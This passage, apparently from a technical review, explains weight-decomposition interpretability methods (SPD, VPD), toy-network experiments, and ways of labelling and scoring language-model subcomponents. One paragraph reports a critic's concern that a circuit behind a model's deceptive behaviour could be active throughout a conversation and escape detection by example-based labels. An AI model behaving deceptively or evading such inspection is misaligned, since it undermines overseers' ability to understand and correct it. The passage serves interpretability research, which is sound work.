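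The number starts in slot i. The next layer applies the circuit's weight, bias and ReLU to it and puts the result in slot j, while a large negative bias holds every other slot at zero. The following layer sends it back to slot i in the same way. The number keeps moving between the two slots, and each move carries out one layer of the circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues give the width of the layers as 21 neurons. Gibson's formula gives 19 (eight slots, eight neurons for one half of the label, and three for the other half in binary), but the difference does not matter here.

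The weights between slots form an 8 × 8 grid, and the circuit (i, j) for a bounce from slot i to slot j has its own entry in column i and row j. The natural decomposition has 64 pieces with one nonzero entry each. But the eight circuits that start in slot 3 together fill column 3, and a matrix with only one nonzero column has rank one. Eight column pieces can therefore replace all 64, as can eight row pieces that each combine the circuits ending in the same slot.

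Suppose circuit (3, 5) is running. With the column pieces, the network needs only column 3, which writes to all eight slots, but the negative bias cancels seven of the results. With the row pieces, it needs only row 5, because the other slots that row reads are empty. With the natural decomposition, it needs only the single entry for that circuit. All three decompositions use one piece per input, so the importance penalty is the same for all three, even though each column or row piece serves eight circuits.

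Gibson's network is hand-built and never runs two circuits at once, so it proves only that such merging is possible. The evidence from trained networks is that Bushnaq and colleagues found pieces they suspected of having different functions for positive and negative readings.

For example, suppose a piece writes along (1, −1) into two ReLU neurons. If the reading is 2, the neurons receive 2 and −2 and output 2 and 0. If the reading is −2, they receive −2 and 2 and output 0 and 2. The sign of the reading therefore determines which neuron is active, and the two neurons can have quite different effects later in the network.

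This piece is also the sum of two pieces that read the same direction it does, one writing along (1, 0) and the other along (0, −1). When the reading is positive, the second piece only makes a negative number more negative, and the ReLU sets that number to zero anyway. When the reading is negative, the same happens to the first piece. Each piece can be removed whenever the other is in use, so the split is valid, but it does not lower the importance penalty.

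### Why frequent use costs more

The frequency penalty provides that reason. For a piece used s times, the penalty is roughly s log₂ s, so splitting those uses equally among eight pieces lowers the total penalty by about 3 per use, because log₂ 8 = 3.

Suppose that all 64 circuits in Gibson's network are equally common and that a batch has 32,768 token positions, as in the language model decomposition. Each column piece is then used 4,096 times and each single-entry piece 512 times. Before weighting, the penalty per position is about 12 for the column pieces and 9 for the single-entry pieces. The single-entry pieces reproduce the output just as well, so training should produce them instead of the columns.

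Bushnaq and colleagues derive the logarithm from the cost of storing a piece. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, and each extra bit halves the rounding error. With b bits, the error δ is proportional to 2⁻ᵇ. They assume that this error does no harm where the piece is unneeded, and that it raises the KL divergence by about aδᵏ at each position that needs the piece, where a and k are constants. To keep the total damage over s uses below a limit ε, the piece must satisfy

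s · aδᵏ < ε

Taking logarithms gives

b > (1/k) log₂ s + constant

If the damage grows with the square of the error (k = 2), a piece used 16 times as often needs two more bits per number. Counting these bits at every use gives a total that grows with s log₂ s.

The derivation assumes that a given error is equally harmful in every subcomponent and on every input. It also counts a piece's description every time the network uses the piece, although one could argue that the description needs to be stored only once. The derivation makes the formula plausible but doesn't show that the formula identifies mechanisms.

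The penalty can also split a piece that a person might want to keep whole. For example, a piece might read along (1, 1) and write "this is a colour word", where inputs about red lie along (1, 0) and inputs about blue lie along (0, 1). This piece is the sum of a red piece that reads along (1, 0) and a blue piece that reads along (0, 1), both of which write the same thing as the original. Each can be removed when the other is in use, so the frequency penalty is lower for the pair than for the original piece.

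The weights and the pattern of use are compatible with the network having either one colour mechanism or two mechanisms with the same output. The frequency penalty is lower for two mechanisms, so minimizing it favours two. If the activations for red and blue overlap in ways that vary with the context, a clean separation may not exist.

Bushnaq and colleagues regard both the rank-one constraint and the frequency penalty as stand-ins for computational simplicity, which they say still has no principled general measure. Rank is a poor measure of it, because having rank one is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a single mechanism. A rotation can be a single mechanism and have rank two, while a column of Gibson's grid has rank one and contains eight circuits.

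### Whether an arbitrary piece is worth reading

Someone might reply that a piece can be useful without being determined. Latitude and longitude are conventions, but they describe well where a city is. A description of a piece can be true even if the piece is arbitrary, and anyone who deletes the piece can calculate from U and V exactly what the matrix will stop writing.

This is correct but incomplete, because many arbitrary pieces are bad conventions. Suppose a model stores a text's formality along one axis of a plane and its length along the other, with 0 as the average, and an identity matrix passes both on. The first piece of the 30-degree split gives the same reading, 0.866, to a text with formality 1 and length 0 and to one with formality 0.5 and length 0.866. Someone labelling the piece would find a vague mixture of formal texts and long ones. Deleting the piece would change the first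 text's values from (1, 0) to (0.25, −0.433), making the text look much less formal and also shorter than average.

An analyst who has identified the whole group can avoid this by choosing an M that aligns the pieces with formality and length. The ambiguity is then useful, because the analyst can pick the axes that suit their purpose. This may be enough for editing, since changing either piece changes the real network in a predictable way.

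The labels would still not show that the network processes formality and length separately. If its output on some inputs depended on formality but not on length, the length piece could be removed for those inputs, and splitting along those axes would require fewer pieces than a rotated split. If every split requires the same number of pieces, the network never uses one property without the other on the data studied. The distinction may then exist in the texts and be useful to the analyst even though the network's computation is not divided that way.

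An easy way to test for this is to use a random rotation to mix a group of pieces that always occur together, then label the new pieces. If the new pieces get equally good labels, the original labels are no evidence that the network has those particular pieces.

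## Experiments on toy networks whose mechanisms are known

Researchers can't check whether a decomposition of a language model has found the right pieces, because nobody knows what those are. They therefore also test their methods on toy networks, which they train on artificial tasks simple enough that they can work out the mechanisms by hand. In 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues ran SPD on several toy networks, including three that Braun and colleagues had already decomposed with APD. Each rank-one piece had its own function in some weight matrices, but in others only the sum of the pieces had one.

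### Five features in two dimensions

The toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes in five numbers, squeezes them into two, and tries to recover the original five:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has two rows and five columns, and b is a list of constants. Each of the five inputs is a feature. During training, each feature is zero 95% of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so two features are rarely nonzero at once. After training, the columns of W typically point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

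Column 3 determines where in the plane the network writes feature 3. If only feature 3 is present, the other four columns multiply zeros. They also matter little when Wᵀ reads the features back out, because the ReLU sets their outputs to about zero. The natural mechanisms are therefore five matrices, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. Each has rank one because it maps one feature to one direction.

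Bushnaq and colleagues ran SPD with 20 pieces. After training, five pieces matched the five columns, and the other 15 had shrunk to almost zero. In a larger network with 40 features in ten dimensions, SPD found a matching piece for each of the 40 columns.

To measure the match, the researchers used the mean maximum cosine similarity. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each column of W, the researchers compared the same column in every piece and kept the highest similarity, then averaged over the columns:

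MMCS = (1/n) Σⱼ max_c cos(P_cⱼ, Wⱼ)

Here n is the number of columns, Wⱼ is column j of W, and P_cⱼ is column j of piece c. This measure ignores length, so another measure divides the length of each best-matching column by the length of the true column.

| Network | Method | Mean maximum cosine similarity | Mean length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
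| 40 features, 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD's pieces point in the right directions but are about 7% to 11% too short. Braun and colleagues suspected that the shortening was a side effect of APD's penalty on rank, which also pushes the pieces to be smaller and which SPD does not use.

A perfect similarity score does not by itself show that each piece contains only one column of W, because a single piece equal to the whole of W would also score 1.000. SPD's rank-one constraint rules this out. All the columns of a rank-one matrix lie along one line through the origin, and no two corners of the pentagon formed by W's columns do, so each piece can match only one column. APD's pieces can have any rank, so checking them requires looking at the pieces themselves, and Braun and colleagues' plots show one column in each.

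The SPD pieces are readable, separable and determined. Each handles one feature, and SPD returned the same pieces from different random starting values. But this is an easy case, because the experimenters chose the features, supplied each as a separate coordinate and made them occur independently, which makes one piece per feature the natural answer.

### An identity matrix in the middle

Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix I between the two steps, so that the network computes ReLU(WᵀIWx + b). The new matrix is a simple example of a mechanism with rank two.

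SPD again found five pieces of W, and it found two pieces of I that add up to the identity. In the larger network it found 40 pieces of W and ten of I. The network needs the pieces of I on almost every input, and they can be interpreted only as a sum. APD failed to find the right mechanisms in this network.

The experiment also tests whether SPD shows feature splitting, the tendency of transcoders to divide a linear map into ever narrower latents when more latents are available. SPD had spare pieces available but did not use them.

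*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) uses the same network to compare a full decomposition with one aimed at only some of the inputs. In the full decomposition, the last matrix splits into five pieces, one per feature, although it receives the same two numbers as the identity matrix. It splits this way because, unlike the identity matrix, its output goes directly into a ReLU, which removes the interference from idle pieces, as in the earlier superposition example.

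Their own method, targeted parameter decomposition, extracts only the pieces of each matrix required for a chosen set of inputs and leaves the rest undivided. When they chose a single feature, the method returned one piece of the identity matrix, and that piece maps the feature's direction in the plane to itself. When they chose three features, it returned the complete rank-two identity.

Someone who had seen only the first result could have labelled the piece accurately but wrongly concluded that the network has a separate mechanism for passing on that feature. Narrow data can make part of a shared operation look as if it has a single purpose. Vigouroux and Sharkey call the values of individual pieces of a higher-rank mechanism "meaningless", because only their sum has to match the network.

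### One hundred functions on fifty neurons

Braun and colleagues designed a third network to compute more functions than it has neurons, which they call compressed computation. It receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1, each nonzero 1% of the time, and has to return x + ReLU(x) for each. A fixed random matrix places the inputs in a residual stream 1,000 numbers wide. The stream carries x to the output, leaving a single MLP with 50 neurons to compute all 100 ReLU functions.

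Training finds a solution in which each function uses several neurons and most neurons serve several functions. This works better than using one neuron for each of 50 functions and leaving out the rest. The outputs are approximate. For one input of 1, where the correct output is 2, the network returns about 1.6.

SPD split the MLP's input matrix into 100 pieces, one for each function. When Bushnaq and colleagues set one input to 0.75 and the others to zero, only the piece for that input was important. To check that each piece also used the right neurons, they multiplied how strongly each neuron reads a function's input by how strongly it affects that function's output. They did this for every function and neuron, and the values for the single pieces almost exactly matched those for the whole network.

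This run started with 100 pieces per matrix, so ending with 100 is not very informative by itself. But a two-layer version started with 400 and also ended with 100 in each input matrix. Vigouroux and Sharkey later ran their targeted method on inputs 5, 10 and 15 and recovered exactly the three matching pieces, which stayed inactive on other inputs. Unlike the pieces of the identity matrix, these pieces are the same whether the analyst studies three functions or all 100.

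SPD split the MLP's output matrix into 50 pieces, but here almost all of them were important whichever input was active. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the pieces together form one component of rank 50. Individually, the pieces did not correspond to particular neurons or functions.

A smaller example shows how one network can support both answers. Suppose three functions share two neurons. The first uses neuron 1, the second uses neuron 2, and the third uses both. When one input is 1 and the others are 0, the neurons' activations are (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), depending on which input is 1.

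In the input matrix, each function has its own input coordinate and its own column, so three pieces can handle one function each. In the output matrix, no piece can handle only the third function. Such a piece would have to give zero on both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it would also give zero on their sum, (1, 1).

The same reasoning applies to the larger network. The 100 inputs lie along linearly independent directions in the residual stream, so a piece of the input matrix can respond to one of them and give exactly zero on the other 99. The output matrix, however, receives the activation patterns for all 100 functions through only 50 neurons. Any piece of it that gives zero on 50 independent patterns gives zero on every pattern in those 50 neurons. The output matrix also has no ReLU after it to remove any leftover response.

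In theory, the 50 pieces could line up with 50 of the patterns, as in the earlier case of three directions in a plane. Each corresponding function would then need only one piece when it occurs alone, which would lower the importance penalty. SPD did not find such a split, so training does not always reach the split with the lowest penalty.

A reader commenting on Bushnaq and colleagues' post about SPD raised two objections. The first was that the input matrix was too easy, because inputs that are not mixtures of one another can be read off without interference. The second was that the method had revealed nothing about the output matrix, which the reader considered the interesting one. The reader argued that if five features pass through a rotation, a good decomposition should return five rank-one maps.

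An SPD co-author replied that the network uses the output matrix as a single linear map. He had once expected networks to read out each function separately, but said this would add a lot of noise for little benefit. He saw no reason to split an operation into five if the network does the same thing to all five features.

This second disagreement is partly about what should count as a mechanism. Five maps would describe the information passing through the matrix, while one map describes what the matrix does to that information. The single map is more accurate for editing, because removing one function from the output matrix disturbs others. A single function can be removed by editing the input matrix instead.

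The first objection is harder to dismiss. A language model may have to recognise more word pairs than its residual stream has dimensions, in which case its input matrices could not read each pair without interference. The author predicted one piece per word pair in that case, but the only evidence here from a space with more features than dimensions is the last matrix of the tiny five-feature network.

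The reader also cited later work arguing that the compressed-computation network does not really compute in superposition. The author agreed that this made the network "not as great a testbed as we originally hoped".

### The earlier method's different answer

APD had split the output matrix by function. Braun and colleagues started with 130 components, expecting some to go unused, and obtained one for each of the 100 functions. Each of these components contained its function's share of both the input and output matrices.

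The result was tested by removing half of the components at random. The output changed only slightly if the component for the active function remained, and the error rose sharply if it was removed. But some components also contained part of a second function, and removing them made the output less accurate when that function was active.

Bushnaq and colleagues, all of whom had also worked on APD, think APD was wrong about the output matrix because k, the number of components it keeps per input, was poorly chosen. Inputs have one nonzero number on average, and each nonzero number takes one component. Keeping the output matrix whole would take another component whenever any number is nonzero, which happens for about 63% of inputs. The answer that SPD later gave therefore needs about 1.6 components per input on average, but k averaged only 1.28.

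They also point out that SPD's pieces match the neurons' contributions more closely and that none contains part of a second function. The argument from the three-function example also supports them. If the output matrix is split into one hundred separate pieces, some combinations of those pieces cannot be removed without changing the output. APD could still return such pieces because its training tested only one combination per input.

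SPD's result is therefore more convincing, but only the input matrix had a correct answer known in advance. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they were originally unsure whether the output matrix contained 100 mechanisms or one. They settled on one after seeing the decomposition.

### How the sparsity setting changes the pieces

SPD has no k, but the weight β on its importance penalty affects how many functions a piece seems to have. When Bushnaq and colleagues made β too small, a single input made many pieces of the input matrix important, and the pieces no longer matched functions one to one. With a suitable β, they got the 100 single-function pieces and the rank-50 component.

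When β was too large, the output matrix split into roughly one piece per function, much as it had with APD. Many of these pieces also had small importance values for other functions. An analyst hoping to find single-function pieces could therefore produce them by increasing the penalty.

Fortunately, a penalty that is too strong leaves signs. Suppose a piece contributes s to an output and has importance g. Its random mask lies between g and 1, so the squared error averages s²(1 − g)²/3. In this experiment the penalty on the piece was βg². The sum of the two is smallest at

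g = s² / (s² + 3β)

With s = 1 and β = 0.01, g is about 0.97, which is close to the correct value of 1. With β = 1, g falls to 0.25, and the masks remove an average of 37.5% of a contribution that the network needs. Training settles on this value because a higher g would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error. Bushnaq and colleagues saw both effects in the toy network, where the importance values fell far below 1 and the reconstruction became poor.

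They recommend checking that at least some importance values reach 1 on most inputs, and that the reconstruction error is no larger than interference from superposition could plausibly cause. They also suggest inserting an identity matrix into a language model and checking that the decomposition returns it as a single high-rank component. This test would be useful because it puts a known mechanism inside a network whose other mechanisms are unknown.

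Choosing k in APD involved a similar trade-off. With k at 1.28, some functions were split across several components. Lowering k to 1 reduced this splitting, but more components then contained two complete functions. In a two-layer network, Braun and colleagues largely solved both problems by limiting each component to rank one in each matrix. This constraint helped separate the real mechanisms because two of these functions cannot fit into one rank-one matrix.

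### Mechanisms that span layers

The last SPD experiments spread the same task over several MLP layers. One network computes 100 functions with two layers of 25 neurons each, and another computes 102 functions with three layers of 17 neurons each. Every function uses neurons in every layer of its network.

SPD split each layer's input matrix into one rank-one piece per function, so a complete function needed two pieces in the two-layer network and three in the three-layer network. The output matrices again acted as a single component, with rank 50 across the two layers and 51 across the three.

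Each input piece is easy to label on its own because it responds to one input. But each piece does only part of the computation, so the label "computes the ReLU of input 7" is true only of the group. Deleting one piece removes only its layer's contribution to the function.

These results are less reliable than the single-layer ones. They varied with the random starting values, and in the two-layer network the pieces' contributions were slightly too large, for reasons Bushnaq and colleagues do not understand. APD did worse. It produced more components that combined two functions in the two-layer network, and it had little success beyond two layers.

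Bushnaq and colleagues also grouped the pieces by hand. They could do this because they had designed the task and knew that all the input pieces active on input 7 belonged together. With a language model, researchers don't know in advance which pieces belong together.

The mechanisms are more complicated within a single matrix in another network, which Braun and colleagues wrote by hand. This network adds up four curves, each with an on/off switch. Ten neurons, typically spread over two layers, produce each curve. Each neuron takes two inputs, the curve's switch and a number x that all four curves share, so one curve's input weights can have rank two.

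APD's components mostly captured one curve each, but some weights ended up in the wrong component, and the researchers picked this example from many runs. The SPD experiments did not include this network. Their only higher-rank mechanisms were used on almost every input, so the experiments do not show how SPD would divide a higher-rank mechanism that is used only occasionally.

Vigouroux and Sharkey built a network to test what happens when two mechanisms do the same job. The network is given a number followed by an equals sign and has to copy the number. During training they randomly switched off one of its two attention layers, so that each layer learned to copy the number alone. The decomposition missed many of the attention pieces. Deleting a piece it had found often caused clear damage when only the other important pieces were present, but almost none in the full network, where a duplicate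 took over. A decomposition can therefore miss some of a network's mechanisms even if all the pieces it finds are real.

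## Labelling and scoring the subcomponents of a language model

Because researchers have no known mechanisms to compare a language model's subcomponents with, they usually judge each subcomponent by collecting the places where the model uses it and checking whether those places have anything in common. Bushnaq and colleagues did this for the small language model they decomposed with VPD. That model is still the main test case for whether single rank-one subcomponents are interpretable.

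### The model and its pieces

They trained the model themselves on about 52 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and code. The model has 67 million parameters, of which about 28 million are in the 24 matrices they decomposed. Nearly all the rest are in a table they did not decompose, which converts tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into predictions at the end.

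VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were still in use at the end of training, where "in use" means having an average importance above one in a million. At a typical token position, the model needs 205 of these, or about 2%. The subcomponents in use are spread unevenly across the layers. The last layer has 3,472 and needs 92 per token, while the second has 848 and needs 19.

### How well the pieces reproduce the model

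Labels for the pieces would be worth little if the pieces together did not behave like the model. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Bushnaq and colleagues measured it with Δ, the leftover part of each matrix, removed:

| What replaces the original weights | Loss | Training compute recovered |
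|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Pieces with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each piece scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss. Loss falls more slowly as training goes on, so a rise of just 0.01 is equivalent to losing about 18% of the training compute.

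The fourth row matters most for labelling, because it shows the result of keeping only the pieces that VPD counts as needed at each position. The loss rises by 0.23, so the typical probability of the correct next token falls from about 6.7% to 5.3%. The model still writes similar text, but its predictions are only as good as they were about an eighth of the way through training. Since the full set of pieces recovers 82%, most of the lost performance comes from removing small contributions by pieces that VPD marks as unneeded, and labels for only the needed pieces don't describe those contributions.

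Bushnaq and colleagues could have improved this figure greatly by including this kind of mask in the training loss. They say that doing so gives almost perfect reconstruction, but that such a score would not be evidence that the pieces capture the model's computation. They compare their result with an earlier experiment in which replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million latents recovered 10% of the training compute. VPD recovers a similar share while replacing every layer, though the comparison assumes that both models used their training compute with similar efficiency.

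The worst-case figures are less reassuring. The search for harmful masks described earlier raised the KL divergence from 0.83 after 20 steps to 40.2 after 320. For comparison, Goodfire reports about 67.2 for setting all the weight matrices to zero. A model that gives each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,277. The search passes that level between 80 and 160 steps, after which the masked model is worse than the equal-probability model.

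### How a piece gets its label

To label a subcomponent, Bushnaq and colleagues run the model over training text and record the positions where the subcomponent's importance is above 0.1. They draw up to 30 of these positions at random and keep 20 tokens of context on each side. They also count the tokens that appear at those positions and the tokens the model predicts there.

The counts show which tokens are common where a piece is in use, and which are more common there than in the text as a whole. Suppose "it" makes up 1% of all text but 90% of the positions where a certain piece is in use. The ratio of the second frequency to the first is 90. If "the" makes up 5% of both, its ratio is 1, and it doesn't help to label the piece. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information, and the labeller receives a list of the tokens that score highest on it.

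Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large language model from Google, labels each piece. Its prompt contains the examples, the counts, a short description of VPD, how often the model under study uses the piece, and which matrix the piece comes from. It returns a label of about eight words and a summary of its reasoning. Bushnaq and colleagues labelled only the 10,000 most frequently used pieces this way, because rarer ones appear too seldom to give a reliable sample.

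Each highlighted token in the examples comes with two numbers. One is the importance and the other is the subcomponent activation:

a = |U| (Vᵀx)

where |U| is the length of the write direction. The factor |U| is there because the separate lengths of U and V are arbitrary, and without it the activations of different pieces would not be comparable.

One subcomponent of the third layer's MLP up matrix shows why activation and importance are both useful. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the model needs it mainly on verbs. In the sentence "I'd like to do something like this", its activation is 19.1 on the first "like" and 12.7 on "do", with an importance of 1 on both. On the second "like", which is not a verb, its activation is 2.9 and its importance is 0. A label based only on which words occur would have included "like" without distinguishing its use as a verb from its other uses.

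Bushnaq and colleagues instruct the labeller to rely mainly on importance and to treat a high activation with low importance as background. They also explain that the sign of an activation means nothing by itself, because reversing the signs of both U and V leaves a piece unchanged. But if a piece has positive activations on one kind of text and negative ones on another, it may have two roles.

This procedure gives much better evidence about when the model depends on a subcomponent than about what the subcomponent writes. The labeller sees the tokens the model predicts, but those predictions depend on every subcomponent in use, and it does not see the write direction itself. A label can therefore fit the inputs on which a subcomponent is used without describing its output.

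### Labels that fit and labels that do not

Many pieces do have a clear pattern of use. Bushnaq and colleagues give these examples from the second layer's attention block:

| Piece | Active on |
|---|---|
| 1.attn.k:218 | the word "it", with or without a capital letter |
| 1.attn.v:42 | coordinating conjunctions such as "and", "or" and "but", and the sign "&" |
| 1.attn.k:290 | line breaks and markers for the end of a text |
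| 1.attn.v:178 | words for position in time and, less strongly, in space, such as "December", "2002", "South" and "far" |
| 1.attn.o:983 | titles and introductions, especially of scientific papers |

Each name gives the layer (counting from 0), the matrix and the number of the piece. The letters k, v and o stand for the key, value and output matrices. Nobody built these pieces by hand or trained them to match a grammatical category, yet one of them neatly covers the coordinating conjunctions.

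Other pieces do not fit a short description. The piece 0.mlp.down:3473 is active on female names and text about women, but also in a range of other contexts, many of them scientific. When the model continues "The princess lost" with "her", this piece is on the main route that carries the information that a princess is female. Someone who studied only that sentence might call it a "female" piece, but that label would be wrong for much of its activity.

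Bushnaq and colleagues, who built the decomposition, could not find a description for the piece 1.attn.o:362. It is active on short stretches of text, as if something opened each stretch and something else closed it, but they could not work out from the examples what the openings and closings were. The automatic labeller still gave it a plausible label, "fires on names, citations, proper nouns and formatting tokens". A label is therefore weak evidence that a piece is readable, and counting labelled pieces would be a poor way to estimate how many are readable.

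Some automatic labels also make a piece seem harder to understand than it is. Two query pieces in the second layer are active mostly just after the first token of a text, but their labels don't mention this. Position in a text is easy to overlook when the labeller is given only an excerpt. Another piece, in the third layer's MLP, seems to matter when, among other things, the model is about to predict an object pronoun, but its label leaves that out.

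An appendix to the same work gives a less selective sample. For each of the six heads in the second layer, Bushnaq and colleagues list the five output pieces whose write directions best match the head's own, using text where a piece for punctuation and similar tokens matters. The lists contain 18 different output pieces. At least four have labels that identify no particular kind of text:

- "heterogeneous subcomponent / lack of clear pattern"
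- "diffuse firing on tokens within words/phrases"
- "fires universally on most tokens"
- "fires broadly on various tokens, promoting line breaks and punctuation"

Four out of 18 is not a reliable estimate of the rate for the whole model, because the ranking favours pieces with large weights, which may be broader than most.

Another weakness is that some labels in the matching lists of value pieces are nearly the same. Three pieces are labelled "punctuation, syntax, and formatting tokens", "fires on punctuation and symbols" and "fires on punctuation, delimiters, and structural boundaries". Each label may be accurate, but readers can't tell from them how the pieces differ or why the model needs all three. The pieces may do different things with punctuation, or they may be parts of one larger mechanism that VPD has split.

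The range of the training text may affect how clean the pieces look. Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed a two-layer model trained on the SimpleStories dataset and found its pieces cleaner. That dataset contains only stories, so it has no scientific papers on which a "female" piece could be active.

### Pieces that are nearly always in use

Examples are least informative for a piece that is important on almost every token. The key piece 1.attn.k:329 is important on 99.8% of tokens, so 30 random examples of its use look much like 30 random passages of text. Yet it has a clear function. Together with a query piece, it makes the model attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues discovered this by studying how the two pieces interact and by removing the query piece, steps that the labelling procedure does not include.

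This is relevant to a criticism from a reader in the forum discussion of VPD. The reader suggested that the method depends on subcomponents that affect only a few tokens, whereas the circuits most worth understanding may be useful on many. The reader gave the example of a circuit behind a model's deceptive behaviour, which might be rare in ordinary text but active much more often after further training. Bushnaq and colleagues replied with the example of the pair for recent tokens. Their example at least partly answers the criticism of the decomposition, but the criticism still applies to the labels, because if a deceptive circuit were active throughout a conversation, a sample of the tokens it was active on would not reveal its purpose.

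### Finding the intruder

A label can be bad because the subcomponent is hard to interpret or because the labeller did a poor job. Intruder detection, which Cao and colleagues also used, avoids this problem by using no labels. A language model acting as judge sees several texts on which the model under study uses a subcomponent and one on which it does not. If the texts that involve the subcomponent have something in common, the judge should easily pick out the other one.

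Suppose the judge receives these five fragments:

- heavy rain closed the coast road
- the fog had lifted by noon
- the committee meets again on Tuesday
- more snow fell overnight
- a warm breeze came from the south

Four of the five fragments are about the weather, so the judge can pick out the one about the committee without a description of the piece. If the piece were also active on legal language, the first two fragments might instead be "the court dismissed the appeal" and "the tenant broke the lease". The committee fragment would no longer stand out, and the judge might have to guess, with a 20% chance of being right.

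Bushnaq and colleagues used importance to decide which texts counted as using a piece. They chose intruders with a similar density of activity, presumably so that the judge could not succeed by noticing how often a piece was active. They compared the pieces with latents from per-layer transcoders, each of which approximates one MLP, and from cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the outputs of several layers.

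VPD's pieces score much worse when any importance above 0 counts as use than when the importance has to exceed 0.1. With the higher threshold, they do about as well as the latents of both kinds of transcoder trained in the usual way, to match the output of each MLP. They do better than the latents of transcoders trained, like VPD, to match the final output of the whole model.

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the higher threshold on the grounds that dropping the weaker uses raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. This is reasonable, since uses that hardly affect the output may be noise. The transcoders also have a cutoff, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch. But the favourable result applies only to a subcomponent's stronger uses, and an analyst who reads every position with nonzero importance will find a less coherent set.

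A good score also leaves room for a second role. Suppose a piece has one role in 90% of its uses and an unrelated role in the other 10%, and the judge sees four random uses and one intruder. The chance that all four uses come from the same role is

0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.66

If the judge is always right in those cases and guesses in the rest, the score is 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.2, or about 0.72. If the two roles are equally common, the same calculation gives 0.30. The test is therefore good at exposing a piece like 0.mlp.down:3473 when its roles are similarly frequent, but poor at it when the second role is rare. Averaging across pieces hides further differences, because an average of 0.6 could mean that every piece scores 0.6 or that half score 1 and half are at chance.

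The test also cannot detect one kind of arbitrariness. When several pieces always work together, an analyst can mix them into new pieces without changing their sum or their importance values. Because Bushnaq and colleagues select texts by importance, the judge would receive the same texts for the mixed pieces as for the originals, and the scores would be identical. A piece can therefore score perfectly even if the choice of that piece over another mixture is arbitrary. Labels are a little more sensitive to mixing, since the labeller also sees the activations, which do change.

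The judge also gets no information about what happens when a piece is removed. High importance predicts that removing a piece would affect the output, but not how, so removing two pieces with equally coherent texts could have completely different effects. For example, if removing one made the model fail to close brackets and removing the other made its predictions worse in no particular direction, only the first would be separable.

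When texts are selected by importance, some of their coherence could come from the large network that predicts importance, if that network groups texts by meaning. The removal tests in training limit this, but they do little where a piece has only a borderline effect. Scoring the same pieces by activation alone would help show how much of the coherence comes from the read directions themselves.

It is also unclear whether the result holds for larger models, since VPD's pieces scored at or near chance in the test by Cao and colleagues.

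### What the comparison with transcoders adds

If subcomponents and latents are about equally coherent, there must be another reason to prefer subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues compared how well VPD and transcoders reproduce the model when each replaces all four MLPs. For the same number of active units, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way. This held whether they counted units per matrix, units per MLP or the total number of parameters in use.

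Part of that advantage came from VPD's training, which aims at the final output. When they trained the transcoders on the final output too, the best ones beat VPD, but only under the conditions they were trained for. Once all four MLPs are replaced, each transcoder after the first can receive either the original model's activations or activations that contain the errors of earlier replacements. For per-layer transcoders, the choice matters a great deal:

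| Method | Rise in loss with original activations | Rise in loss with earlier errors included |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | as low as 0.18 | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | about 1.6 to 2.2 | as low as 0.32 |
| VPD | about 0.32 to 0.42 | about 0.32 to 0.42 |

These rises for VPD are larger than the 0.23 rise from keeping the needed pieces throughout the model, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

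If a transcoder had only learned what its MLP does, changing the source of its inputs should matter less. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained with earlier errors learn to compensate for those errors. A latent in such a transcoder may have a good label for something the original model never does. A subcomponent avoids this problem because it is part of a sum that closely matches the original weights.

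The comparison was somewhat uneven because VPD's training run used about 13 billion tokens, while each transcoder's used 500 million. More training might improve the transcoders' reconstruction, but it may not stop them from compensating for errors. The comparison also covers only the MLPs, because these transcoders do not decompose attention.

### Golf and basketball in GPT-2 small

Labelling from examples requires a lot of text, but Christensen and Smith's earlier work on GPT-2 small used only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They trained an adapted version of SPD on them for 20,000 steps and found 96 active subcomponents. Two subcomponents in the first layer's MLP were active only on "obe" (the end of "Kobe") and "Bryant", and one was active only on "Woods".

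With so little text, the pattern of use cannot support a label. A piece that is active only on "Woods" could represent golf, forests or Tiger Woods himself, and two sentences cannot distinguish these. Christensen and Smith therefore tested the pieces by changing the original model. For each piece, they took the unit vectors û and v̂ along its write and read directions and replaced the matrix W with

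W − (ûᵀWv̂) ûv̂ᵀ

The number ûᵀWv̂ measures how strongly the original matrix turns the read direction into the write direction. Suppression reduces this number to zero by subtraction, whereas deleting the piece removes only that piece's contribution. If the strength is 3 and the piece accounts for 2 of it, deletion leaves 1 and suppression leaves 0. Suppression therefore tests a pair of directions in the original model, regardless of which pieces contribute to the strength between them.

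Suppressing the "Woods" piece made "golf" much less likely. The largest effect on "basketball" required suppressing both of the other pieces, probably because "Kobe" suggests basketball even without the surname. The edits left unrelated facts largely unaffected in a test on 100 statements of fact written by GPT-5.

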